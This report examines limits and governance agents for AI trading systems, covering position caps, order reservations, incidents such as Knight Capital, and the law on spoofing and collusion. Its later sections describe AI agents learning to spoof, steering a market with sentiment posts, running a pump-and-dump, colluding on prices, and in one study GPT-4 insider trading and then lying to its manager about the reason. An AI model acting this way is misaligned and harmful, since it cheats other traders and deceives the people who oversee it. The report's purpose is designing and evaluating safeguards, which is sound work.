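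Each firm chooses its own thresholds, since neither rule specifies numbers. RTS 6 requires a firm to base its market and credit limits on factors such as its capital, strategy and experience.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), an audit of published trading agents, still describes both rules as mandatory for conventional algorithmic trading. The UK has its own version of RTS 6, and the latest update to the relevant chapter in the handbook of its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is dated 23 October 2025. The copy on the UK government's legislation website is marked as not yet including some changes, so a firm that programs its limits from it could be using an outdated text.

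### A limit that blocked nothing

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update cost Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that Knight used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that Knight had not used since 2003. Knight had since moved the code that counted completed shares, so the server didn't detect when it had filled an order and kept sending more orders.

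In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others.

A cap on order size would have done little, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. Knight's price collar of 9.5 per cent did not apply to the 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened and were intended for the opening auction.

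The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the account to any control that could block orders, so nothing happened automatically when it passed the limit. Knight's main risk monitor was a detector that people had to watch. It displayed positions without their limits, so staff had to remember the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but they didn't generally read such messages.

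Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades a second, so an alert after five seconds would have come after about 7,000 trades. The SEC points to a simpler control that Knight lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving the server with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the server has already bought 600, it should order no more than another 400. This test works for an order of any size, so nobody has to decide in advance what size is suspicious.

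Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5.

### Several agents, one cap

Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but no automatic limit on the firm's combined exposure. A system with several agents can have the same gap.

Suppose an account has $10 million of equity, and a rule caps any one stock at 5 per cent, or $500,000. Three agents each hold $400,000 of the same stock. If the governance agent checks each agent's holding separately, all three pass, because each is only 4 per cent of the account. But together they hold $1.2 million, or 12 per cent.

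An aggregate limit applies the cap to the agents' combined holding. It would block any further purchase of the stock, but it doesn't determine which agent should sell to remove the existing $700,000 excess. If the three agents share the reduction equally, each has to sell about $233,000. This is simple but may disrupt all three strategies, so the firm might prefer to close the position of the agent with the weakest reason to hold it.

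The firm also has to decide how to add up long and short positions. Knight's purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion but differed by only $350 million, so a limit on the difference would have counted only about a twentieth of the total. Long and short positions offset each other's risk only if their prices move together, and Knight's were in different companies.

### Two orders at the same moment

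A combined total can still be out of date. Suppose the agents share the $500,000 cap and the account holds $400,000 of the stock. Agents A and B each propose to buy another $80,000 at once. The program checks A's order, calculates a holding of $480,000, and approves it. It then checks B's order before A's trade has reached the account's records, gets the same result, and approves that too. If both orders trade, the account holds $560,000.

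To prevent this, the program must reserve room for A's order when approving it. The check and the reservation must form a single step that no other order can interrupt. After A's approval, the program counts $400,000 of shares and $80,000 of reserved room, which leaves $20,000 for B. If A's order trades, the reservation becomes part of the holding. If A cancels the order or the exchange rejects it, the program releases the room.

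RTS 6 similarly requires firms to count every order towards their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it to a market. A governance agent needs to reserve room under the limit slightly earlier, when it approves an order, because B's order could otherwise pass its check after A's is approved but before A's is sent. Knight's position limits did not include outstanding orders.

If an agent has offered $100,000 of the stock for sale, the program should not count that amount as room for new purchases until the sale goes through, because the offer might never find a buyer. If the connection to the broker fails, the program should keep each reservation until it can confirm what happened to that order.

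### Cutting an order to fit

With $20,000 of room left, the governance agent can reject B's order for $80,000 or cut it to $20,000. The largest permitted purchase is the cap minus the current holding and all reserved room, or zero if the result is negative. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a gate that allows, limits or blocks each order proposed by a language model trading cryptocurrency.

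In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) tested a gate, which they call a shield, that corrects orders in this way. Their trading agent learned through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving rewards for good results. It was not a language model. The agent had to sell 100,000 shares on two exchanges in one simulated day. Every minute, it proposed how many shares to sell on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept.

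The agent could sell no more than 10 per cent of the recent trading volume on either exchange. It also had to stay within a set distance of the best current bid, for example 0.5 per cent. The shield applied two formulas:

Permitted shares = the smaller of the proposed number and 0.10 × recent volume

Permitted price = the higher of the proposed price and 0.995 × best bid

If 4,000 shares have traded recently and the best bid is $50, an order to sell 600 shares at $49 or more becomes an order to sell 400 at $49.75 or more. The agent can try to sell the other 200 shares later. The higher minimum price may delay the sale, but it prevents the agent from selling too cheaply.

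Over 100 simulated days, the agent with the shield never broke these limits, while an agent without it broke them 1.7 times a day on average. The difference in selling costs was not statistically significant. Both agents had been penalised in training for proposing forbidden orders. When Borjigin and He turned the shield off halfway through a run, the agent soon tried to sell about 20 per cent of a minute's volume, so the penalties alone had not taught it to stay within the cap.

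Borjigin and He also tested a strategy that tried to sell everything immediately. Their results list no breaches for it, although it took about 100 per cent of a minute's volume, ten times the cap, and they do not explain why. The shield's guarantee depends on an estimate based on recent volume, so if trading suddenly slows, an order within the cap may exceed 10 per cent of the volume in the minute when it trades. Borjigin and He also proposed cryptographic proofs that would let an auditor confirm compliance without seeing the trades, but they only imitated this step.

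Percentage caps like this one are easy to apply across exchanges, because an agent that stays below 10 per cent of the volume on each exchange also stays below 10 per cent of their combined volume. But two agents with separate shields could sell nearly 20 per cent of the volume between them, so they too would need an aggregate limit.

### When an order is probably a mistake

Reducing an order to fit the limits makes sense when the order is slightly too large. If an order is thousands of times too large, someone has probably made a mistake, and even the part that fits within the limits may be unwanted.

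On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The FCA found that an input error instead created a basket worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount.

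The controls that blocked $255 billion were hard limits. The trader also received pop-up warnings about the amount, but these were soft limits, which poor design allowed the trader to override, according to Better Regulation. A hard limit of even $1 billion on the whole basket would have blocked it before any of it reached the algorithm.

A soft limit is useful if the person who sees the warning has a good reason for an unusual order. In this case, the warnings went to the person who had made the mistake. A trading agent that can dismiss warnings about its own orders has the same weakness. The exception procedure in RTS 6 avoids this by requiring other people to verify and authorise the order.

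The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024), partly for breaking its rule on algorithmic trading.

### Orders that reduce risk

A cap on the value of a holding can block sales that would reduce an account's risk. Suppose a rise in price takes a holding to $600,000, above its $500,000 cap, and an agent proposes to sell $50,000 of it. A program that only checks whether the resulting holding is below the cap would refuse the sale, because the remaining $550,000 is still above the cap. A maximum order value can cause a similar problem if the account needs to sell a large position quickly.

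The program should therefore exempt an order from these caps if it moves a position closer to zero, but the exemption has to end at zero. If an account owns 1,000 shares and an agent sells 1,500, the first 1,000 close the position and the other 500 create a new short position, so the ordinary limits should apply to those 500. Reservations are needed here as well, because two agents might each sell the same 1,000 shares. Each would seem to be reducing risk, but together they would leave the account short by 1,000.

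The price collar and message limit should still apply, because a program stuck in a loop can sell as easily as it can buy. Closing a position can also increase risk if that position was offsetting another, as in the earlier pair of oil companies. A firm that uses such pairs needs to measure the risk of the whole account before it grants the exemption.

The exemption also shouldn't cover transfers that give assets away. An OpenAI employee built a cryptocurrency trading bot named Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and instructed it to "make no mistakes". Days later, on 22 February 2026, the bot tried to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent its entire holdings. Finder, a personal finance company, reports that the bot valued the holdings at about $250,000.

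A position cap would not have stopped the transfer, because the transfer reduced the bot's holdings to zero. A suitable rule would limit each payment to a fixed amount or a small share of the balance. A program can enforce such a rule, unlike an instruction to make no mistakes. Finder lists similar controls at Coinbase, where customers can limit an agent's capital, assets and trade size and keep its money in a separate account. It found no separate account in Webull's disclosures, which describe a direct connection to the customer's main account.

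### After a loss limit

When an account breaches a loss limit, the governance agent can stop further trading or sell the account's positions. Wang and Saxena compared these responses in a simulated market for one stock. They asked three language models how they would trade 300 shares in various situations. They then simulated hundreds of agents that traded according to the models' answers, making a new decision every four minutes.

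In one scenario, a large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2 per cent, similar to the fall in the American "flash crash" of 2010. When the market also contained 400 agents that behaved like a DeepSeek model, the price fell by 17.3 per cent, because the agents sold as it dropped. Wang and Saxena then capped each position at 300 shares and barred any agent from trading once it had lost more than 3 per cent. With these limits, the fall was again 9.2 per cent.

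The researchers also tested a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically when the price falls to a set level. With a 3 per cent threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first agents' sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger sales by other agents, and these triggered still more.

This result complicates the case for always letting an account sell. One small account can usually sell without much effect on the price, but hundreds selling at the same threshold will move it. The simulation also favours waiting, because it includes traders who know the stock's true value and buy whenever the price is below it. Even when Wang and Saxena tested a permanent 8 per cent fall in that value, investors whose agents sold without limits did worse than those who held their shares. But none of these investors had borrowed money, which can force an account to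 sell. A firm could stop the agent after a breach and let a person or a fixed program reduce the position gradually.

Loss limits also act late. When a false news report caused the simulated agents to sell, 6 per cent of runs with 400 agents crashed despite the limits, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Adding a program that froze all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall prevented these crashes.

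### Limits missing from published trading agents

Wang and Saxena looked for these controls in an audit of 15 academic designs for trading with language models, including TradingAgents. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to respond. The fastest configuration of TradingAgents took more than four minutes to reach a decision. At Knight's average rate, a faulty system could make about 350,000 trades in that time.

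Seven of the designs had an official code release, and none enforced a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the language model. In the TradingAgents code, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. The FinAgent code contains a strategy with a stop-loss but never uses it. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

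Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much of the code review, in three separate runs for each release. The runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. Wang and Saxena also used a fixed program to search for code that places orders or limits risk, and checked the disputed findings against the code.

None of the releases can send an order to a broker. They are research prototypes that produce trading decisions or test them on past prices, so the missing limits have not put anyone's money at risk. But a developer who connects one of them to a real account would have to add the limits. Because no trade leaves the system, the TradingAgents code doesn't show whether its fund manager can stop one.

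The broker's own limits would not enforce the customer's. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to prevent erroneous orders and control their own credit and capital risk. An agent's order to put all of a customer's cash into one stock may be well within the broker's limits, even if the customer wanted no more than 5 per cent in any one company.

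## Rules against manipulation, misuse of information and collusion

A program can check a position cap using only the order and the current state of the account. Conduct rules, which forbid certain ways of trading, usually take more information to check. Suppose an agent owns 1,000 shares and the highest bid is $50. The agent bids for 5,000 more shares at several prices just below $50. Other traders read this as demand and raise their bids to $50.05. The agent sells them its 1,000 shares and cancels its bids. Every order may have been within the limits, but the sequence is illegal if the agent never meant to buy the 5,000 shares.

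An honest agent can leave the same record as a manipulative one. It might bid for 5,000 shares, read bad news about the company, sell what it holds and cancel the bids. To tell the two apart, a governance agent needs to know what happened before and after each order, and sometimes why the agent placed it.

### What the law prohibits

The US Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and other derivatives, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices. FINRA's Rule 5210, which applies to American stockbrokers, describes layering without mentioning intent. It describes a frequent pattern in which a party places several orders on one side of the book, supply or demand changes, and the party then trades on the other side before cancelling the first orders.

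A wash trade creates the appearance of activity without changing who owns the asset or bears its risk. Under the same FINRA rule, accidental trades between a firm's own orders are generally acceptable, but the firm must have procedures to prevent a pattern of such trades by a single algorithm or related algorithms. Agents that trade independently for the same firm could easily produce this pattern if one buys a stock while another sells it.

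The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits insider dealing, which means trading on inside information. Inside information is precise, not public, and likely to have a significant effect on the price if published. For anyone who executes orders for clients, it can include a client's pending order. The regulation therefore covers front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of a client's order to profit from the price change the order will cause.

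Collusion between competing firms falls mainly under competition law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The Market Abuse Regulation also covers people who collaborate to dominate the supply of or demand for an asset and so fix its price.

| Practice | What a program can observe | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An order and its cancellation | Whether the trader already planned to cancel when placing it |
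| Layering | Orders at several prices, a trade on the other side, then cancellations | Whether the first orders were genuine |
| Wash trading | A self-match, or repeated trades between the same accounts | Whether one owner controls both accounts, and why they traded |
| Front-running | A firm's trade shortly before its client's | Whether the trader knew of the client's order and used it |
| Insider dealing | Access to a document, followed by a trade | Whether the document held inside information that influenced the trade |
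| Collusion | Prices or quantities that move together, and any messages | Whether the firms agreed on them |

### Intent when the trader is a program

If a person designs a program to spoof, a court can look for intent in the program's design. In 2015, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia, which was the first criminal conviction under the US ban on spoofing. His programmer testified that Coscia had wanted large orders to act as a decoy. The trading record supported this. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders traded, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones did.

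Intent is harder to find if the owner told an agent only to make a profit. Guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, excludes reckless trading from spoofing. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) suggests that inadvertent spoofing by an agent may therefore not currently be a violation. The European regulation is stricter. It bans orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and a regulator doesn't have to prove intent.

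Language-model agents often write out a plan before they act, which gives investigators another kind of evidence. A plan to cancel an order before it trades would be strong evidence of intent, but the absence of such a plan proves little because the text may leave out things that influenced the model's choice.

An owner who receives an alert that an agent repeatedly places and cancels orders in this way, and leaves it running, will struggle to claim that the pattern is accidental.

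A governance agent can largely avoid judging intent by enforcing a stricter rule than the law. For instance, it could refuse a sale while the same account has large, recent bids close to the market price. Fixed code can check this, but the rule would also block market makers' legitimate sales throughout the day.

### A trader that learned to spoof

Byrd's 2022 experiment shows how an agent can learn to spoof without being told to. The agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning and was not a language model, traded in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Ten of them predicted price movements from the order book, so false orders could mislead them. The agent could buy immediately, bid slightly below the market price, sell, cancel its bids, replace them, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit from each completed trade minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

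Byrd wrote a program that spoofs, then trained a neural network to distinguish its behaviour from that of the other traders. The network scores each sequence of 20 consecutive actions from 0 to 1. In a test on about 520,000 sequences, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alerts.

Byrd then tried two ways of using this detector during training. Reward shaping multiplies the reward for a profitable trade by 1 minus the detector's score, so a profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.8 counts as $200. Before the agent acts, action reranking adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, scores the result, and reduces the estimated value of actions that would look like spoofing. The agent is then less likely to choose them.

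| Agent | Average detector score | Agent's average profit | Average result for traders who read the order book |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unable to leave or cancel waiting orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, rewarded for profit only | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The agent rewarded only for profit scored almost as high as a fixed spoofing strategy, which averaged 0.842. It had no concept of spoofing and repeated a sequence of actions that had earned high profits. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) show in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* that manipulative strategies exist even in a simple mathematical model of how trades move prices, so a learning agent may well find one.

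Both training methods reduced the score by about 90% or more, and Byrd concludes that the agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The last two columns give some reason to doubt this. The retrained agents earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and traders who relied on the order book still lost about 48 times as much. Some of this may be legitimate profit from waiting orders, which the restricted agent could not use. But the agents may also have learned to mislead other traders in ways the detector doesn't recognise. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because Byrd defines spoofing as a high score. Byrd acknowledges that the method inhibits only behaviour the detector can recognise.

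The detector also had an easy task. It did nearly as well when its only input was whether each action was an order or a cancellation. This suggests that the simulated honest traders rarely cancelled orders the way the spoofer did, though real market makers cancel orders constantly.

Neither method makes spoofing impossible. Action reranking treats an action with the highest possible detector score as if its estimated value were zero, but the agent can still choose it. A firm that wants a hard rule also needs a gate.

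Spoofing can also involve several agents, with one placing the misleading bids and another making the sale. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a detector beside each trading model and another that combines orders from the whole firm, because the detectors beside individual models could not detect spoofing spread across agents. They have not tested this arrangement.

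### When the harm is partly in the messages

In a pump-and-dump scheme, someone who owns an asset promotes it with false or exaggerated claims, then sells it after the price rises. A gate that checks only orders never receives those claims.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning trader control over a language model that wrote social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose an order and a number from −1 to 1, which set how negative or positive the next post would be. The trader received no explanation of what the number did. A second agent read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of their overall sentiment. Byrd ran the two agents together on recorded Nasdaq orders for nine securities.

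The trader made an average daily profit of roughly $803 per security when its posts reached the second agent, about 50 per cent more than the $533 it made when it didn't post. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to use its posts to influence the market. Byrd's later paper on the subject, *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, was presented in November 2025.

The evidence for manipulation is weaker than the 50 per cent suggests. The second agent's average loss grew by 14 per cent, or only about $2.45 a day, while the trader gained $270, so most of the gain must have come from somewhere else. Profits also varied widely, with a standard deviation above $1,300 for seven of the nine securities, and Byrd reports no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. The experiment does show how easily a developer can build a system in which profit depends on what an agent publishes as well as on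 what it trades.

### One verdict at a time

In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a governance agent judges requests individually. They built a simulated cryptocurrency exchange for ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents could trade, send public and private messages, and create their own tokens. Li and colleagues gave the agents adversarial roles and told one, GoldenWhale, to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract buyers and plan an exit. The experiment therefore measures how the governance agent handles such a scheme, not whether agents would invent one.

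In four of the eight runs, a language model judged each financial request before it reached the exchange. The model could allow, flag or block the request, but flagged requests still went ahead. It received the proposed action, some of the agent's memory and up to five of the agent's earlier messages, but not the agent's inbox or the other agents' messages. It could not block messages.

In the first round of one run, GoldenWhale created a token called MOON, kept about 35 million units, and privately asked the promoter, CryptoGuru, to create "community momentum". In the second round, CryptoGuru bought MOON and publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold, while privately planning to sell in round five. A third agent, HappyTrader, cited this recommendation and bought 1.77 million units. The judge allowed the purchase, which was unremarkable on its own.

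In round three, the judge blocked sales by GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru. It blocked GoldenWhale again in each of rounds 49 to 52. In round 53, it flagged GoldenWhale's next request but did not block it, and by the end of the round GoldenWhale's MOON balance had fallen from 35 million to zero.

The judge flagged the creation of the token as a possible pump-and-dump in the first round, but a flag had no effect on that request or any later one. The judge could also approve a new attempt by GoldenWhale after blocking earlier ones. A governance agent could instead open a case for the token, record who controls the supply, who has promoted it and who has bought it, and hold any further sale by the organisers until a person has reviewed it. Li and colleagues recommend carrying unresolved risk forward in this way, but they did not test a gate that does so.

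Across the four runs, the judge labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as possible misconduct. It blocked 503 of these, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266. It blocked 46 per cent of the requests it labelled as pump-and-dump, 11 per cent of those it labelled as coordinated manipulation and none of the 41 it labelled as spoofing. The same judge chose both the label and the verdict, so these percentages are not error rates.

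The gate may still have done some good. In a rising market, GoldenWhale's account gained an average of 7 per cent in the two runs with the gate and 47 per cent in the two without it, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. Li and colleagues do not claim that anyone lost money on MOON. HappyTrader sold half its holding in round three and then had slightly more cash than before it bought.

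### Information barriers between agents

Banks that advise on mergers also trade shares, so they use information barriers to keep advisers' confidential documents from traders. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, a firm that possessed inside information can defend its trades by showing that effective barriers kept the information from the person who decided to trade and from anyone who influenced the decision. The text refers to a "natural person", so it is unclear how the defence applies if an agent made the decision.

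Agents can pass information to one another through shared memory, summaries and message logs. If a research agent reads a confidential merger plan and writes "strong outlook for the target company" to a shared file, a trading agent can act on that information without opening the plan. An information barrier therefore has to cover what agents write after reading a confidential document, as well as the document itself. The governance agent can label each confidential document, apply the same label to anything an agent writes after reading it, and refuse to pass labelled text to a trading agent.

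The check should come before the trading agent reads the text. Once the agent has read it, nobody can observe whether the information affected a particular trade, and telling a language model to ignore something in its input doesn't remove it. If information leaks through, the firm can give the decision to a new copy of the agent that hasn't received it.

Refusals can also reveal confidential information. If a governance agent blocks every purchase of one company's shares and gives "confidential deal" as the reason, the trading agent learns that a deal exists. Firms can avoid this by giving the same general reason for many kinds of refusal, or by having a person review the trade without telling the agent why.

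*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) shows what an agent might do without such a barrier. GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio at a firm under pressure to improve its results. A colleague sent it a tip about an unannounced merger, although its manager had made clear that the firm did not accept insider trading. GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of runs and usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

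A gate that checked only the order would have found an ordinary purchase of listed shares, and a gate that asked the agent for its reason would usually have received a false answer. A barrier on incoming messages could have removed the tip, and a log of what the agent had read would have shown that its explanation was false.

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, like GPT-4, concealed insider trading when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused the scenario in a 2025 study of how to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Neither study shows how often the newer models that brokers now offer would do the same.

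### Collusion without an agreement

Several experiments have found that profit-seeking agents can come to behave like a cartel without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over many rounds. The agents soon charged more than competing firms would, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

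In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied traders that had private information about an asset's value and learned by reinforcement learning. If they all traded aggressively on this information, the price would soon reveal it and their profits would shrink. The traders learned to hold back, for two reasons. In some markets, if one trader traded too much, the others came to punish it by trading aggressively themselves. In other markets, the traders had lost money by chance on early aggressive trades and stopped trying them.

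Rogelberg (2025) reported this work for Fortune in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*. Under the second mechanism, the traders separately made the same mistake, which happened to be profitable for all of them. They did not plan this, although the word "cartel" suggests a plan.

*Institutional AI* tests whether a governance agent can discourage collusion. In its experiment, two firms run by language models decide each round how much to make of two products. The more they make of a product, the lower its price. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival can. In an earlier version of this market by Lin and colleagues, language-model firms divided the products between them, so that each dominated one.

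The study compared three arrangements. The first had no rules, the second added a written ban on collusion to each firm's instructions, and the third used a published list of violations and penalties enforced by a fixed program. The program checked for signs of a violation, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then imposed fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm from the market. Every round, each firm received a notice of its current status and how to improve it.

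The design follows a condition for deterrence, p × S ≥ G, where p is the chance that the program detects and penalises the violation, S is the expected cost of the penalty, and G is the extra profit from colluding. If dividing the market is worth $300 a round and the program penalises it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $600.

The researchers ran each arrangement 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

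| Arrangement | Average grade | Runs graded severe |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban only | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Published penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban did little, much like the rules in the seller's instructions in Shi and colleagues' negotiations. With GPT-5 Mini, the average grade was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Published penalties lowered the grade for every model and pair. This is better evidence of deterrence than the trust score in GaaS, because the fines reduced the profit the agents were trying to earn. But the agents with penalties also received regular notices with advice, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

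A more serious problem is that the program penalised the same signs that determine the grades, so the firms had a direct incentive to lower their grades, whether or not customers benefited. The grades depend on how far the firms divided the products, compared with two firms that each choose their own best output.

Judging by the firms' profits, customers may not have been paying more in the first place. With the demand and costs that Lin and colleagues used, two firms acting independently would charge about $63 for each product and together earn about $2,889 a round. The ungoverned firms in *Institutional AI* earned an average of $79,829 per run, less than independent firms would earn in 28 rounds. Lin and colleagues ran their market for 50 rounds, and the agents in *Institutional AI* could see the last 30. If the new runs lasted at least 30 rounds, the firms graded as colluding earned less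 than independent firms would have. Each may have just made a lot of the product that it could make cheaply.

In the United States, firms that watch each other and keep prices high do not break the law unless they have agreed to do so. The EU also prohibits looser forms of coordination, but its highest court has held that parallel behaviour proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation. A governance agent that fines firms on the basis of market shares alone would therefore penalise conduct that may be lawful and sometimes efficient.

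High prices cost customers the same whether or not the sellers agreed on them, and learning algorithms can produce high prices without leaving any communication for an investigator to find. The economist Joseph Harrington has therefore proposed banning certain kinds of pricing algorithms, so that a court would examine the program instead of searching for an agreement.

Competition law generally treats a company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single party, so two agents at one firm cannot form an illegal cartel. They can still manipulate a market together, but the firm's governance agent has access to both sets of orders. It usually has no access to a rival firm's orders or instructions, so if the prices set by one of its firm's agents begin to follow those of a rival's agent, it has little basis for deciding whether the two are coordinating or responding to the same news.

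## Preventing violations, detecting them, and what a clean record shows

When a governance agent can't tell whether an order belongs to a forbidden pattern, it can block the order or let it through and raise an alert. A mistaken block stops a legitimate trade, and a mistaken alert wastes a reviewer's time. Evaluating a control therefore requires measuring how much harm it prevents, how many violations it detects, and how much it burdens traders who have done nothing wrong.

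A control can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A gate that refuses every order prevents every violation but makes trading impossible. A detector that flags every order catches every violation, but it prevents none and doesn't help reviewers tell which orders broke a rule. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) sorts risk controls by whether they act before an order, during trading or afterwards. Timing also affects measurement, because a gate changes which orders a later detector receives.

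### A simulated market for testing controls

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) takes these measurements separately, using a simulated order book with one asset and one account under test. Background orders normally offer 10 lots (standard quantities of the asset) at each of three buy prices and three sell prices. The researchers generate the random price movements before a session starts, so they can run the same 12 minutes of trading with and without a control.

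The tests covered two gates, whose size limits are multiples of the market depth, the quantity others offer at the best prices. The per-order gate rejects any order that is larger than twice the depth, would put the account at a third price level on one side, or would trade against the account's own orders. The aggregate gate applies the same rules and also caps the account's total waiting orders on each side at twice the depth.

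The detector is a fixed program that searches the accepted orders for self-matches and for three patterns that resemble spoofing and layering. For those three, it checks the orders that an account cancelled after trading on the other side. It raises an alert if they include a single order of at least three times the depth, orders at three or more prices, or several orders that together reach three times the depth. Nandi and colleagues chose these thresholds themselves, and the patterns don't establish the intent that US law requires for spoofing.

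### Two language models under the gates

Claude Haiku 5.5 traded the accounts under test in 1,440 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 240. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, and replied with new orders. Its task was to buy 40 lots cheaply in half the sessions and to act as a market maker in the rest. In some sessions, the model's instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

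Neither model set off an alert on the buying task. As market makers, they set off alerts only for self-matches, when a new order traded with one that the model had left in the book. Haiku did this in 3 of 240 sessions without a gate. Sonnet did it more often:

| Sonnet 5.5 as market maker | Sessions with an alert | Average two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No gate | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Reminder only | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
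| Aggregate gate only | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Reminder and aggregate gate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

Two-sided fills are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, so they measure how much the model traded as a market maker should. The gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 3.2 lots a session, or 15 per cent.

Only 16 of the gate's 89 rejections came from the ban on self-matches, while 63 came from the limit on price levels and 9 from the aggregate cap. The limit on price levels guards against layering, but no ungated session produced a layering alert. Sonnet was quoting at several prices, as market makers often do. A gate that only banned self-matches might have prevented the same alerts while rejecting fewer orders, though Nandi and colleagues did not test one.

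The gate rejected 16 self-matches, so Sonnet was still submitting orders that would have traded against its own. The gate blocked these trades without making Sonnet choose its orders more carefully. The reminder did change Sonnet's choices, since Sonnet triggered fewer alerts even without the gate. In the pricing and negotiation experiments, by contrast, written rules had little effect.

The reminder reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots a session and had no detectable benefit, as Haiku had hardly ever self-matched anyway. With the reminder, 45 of Haiku's 360 market-making sessions were incomplete because the simulator couldn't read at least one of its replies, compared with 4 of 360 without it. Nandi and colleagues left incomplete sessions out of their comparisons, so the reminder may have done more harm than the drop in fills shows.

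### How a gate can guarantee zero alerts

Nobody needed to run the gated sessions to know how many alerts they would produce. Under the aggregate gate, the answer was always going to be zero. With a depth of 10 lots, the thresholds are:

| Pattern | Detector raises an alert at | Aggregate gate permits at most |
|---|---|---|
| One large order | 30 lots | 20 lots |
| Orders at several prices | 3 price levels | 2 price levels |
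| Large combined total | 30 lots | 20 lots |
| Self-match | Any self-match | None |

The combined total takes a little more work to prove, because an account can build it up over several orders. Suppose the account has several buy orders waiting when it makes a sale. The gate accepted the most recent of these only because it and the buy orders already waiting totaled 20 lots or less. Since then, no order has joined the group, and the existing orders can only have shrunk through trades or cancellations. The total at the time of the sale is therefore still at most 20 lots, and the detector needs 30 to raise an alert, so it cannot raise one.

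The result also holds if the depth changes between orders. The gate limits the total to twice the depth at the time of the latest order. The detector fires only if the total reaches three times the largest depth recorded for any order in the group. Since the latest depth can't exceed the largest, the total can never reach that threshold. In general, if the gate's multiple is lower than the detector's, the detector cannot fire on orders that passed the gate.

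A firm that installs a gate to block violating orders and then reports that its alerts have fallen to zero has confirmed that the gate works. It has learned nothing about the agents or the detector, because the alerts would have fallen to zero even if the detector were broken. To learn about the agents, the firm should run the detector on all the orders they proposed, including those the gate rejected. It also has to test the detector itself on orders the gate hasn't filtered.

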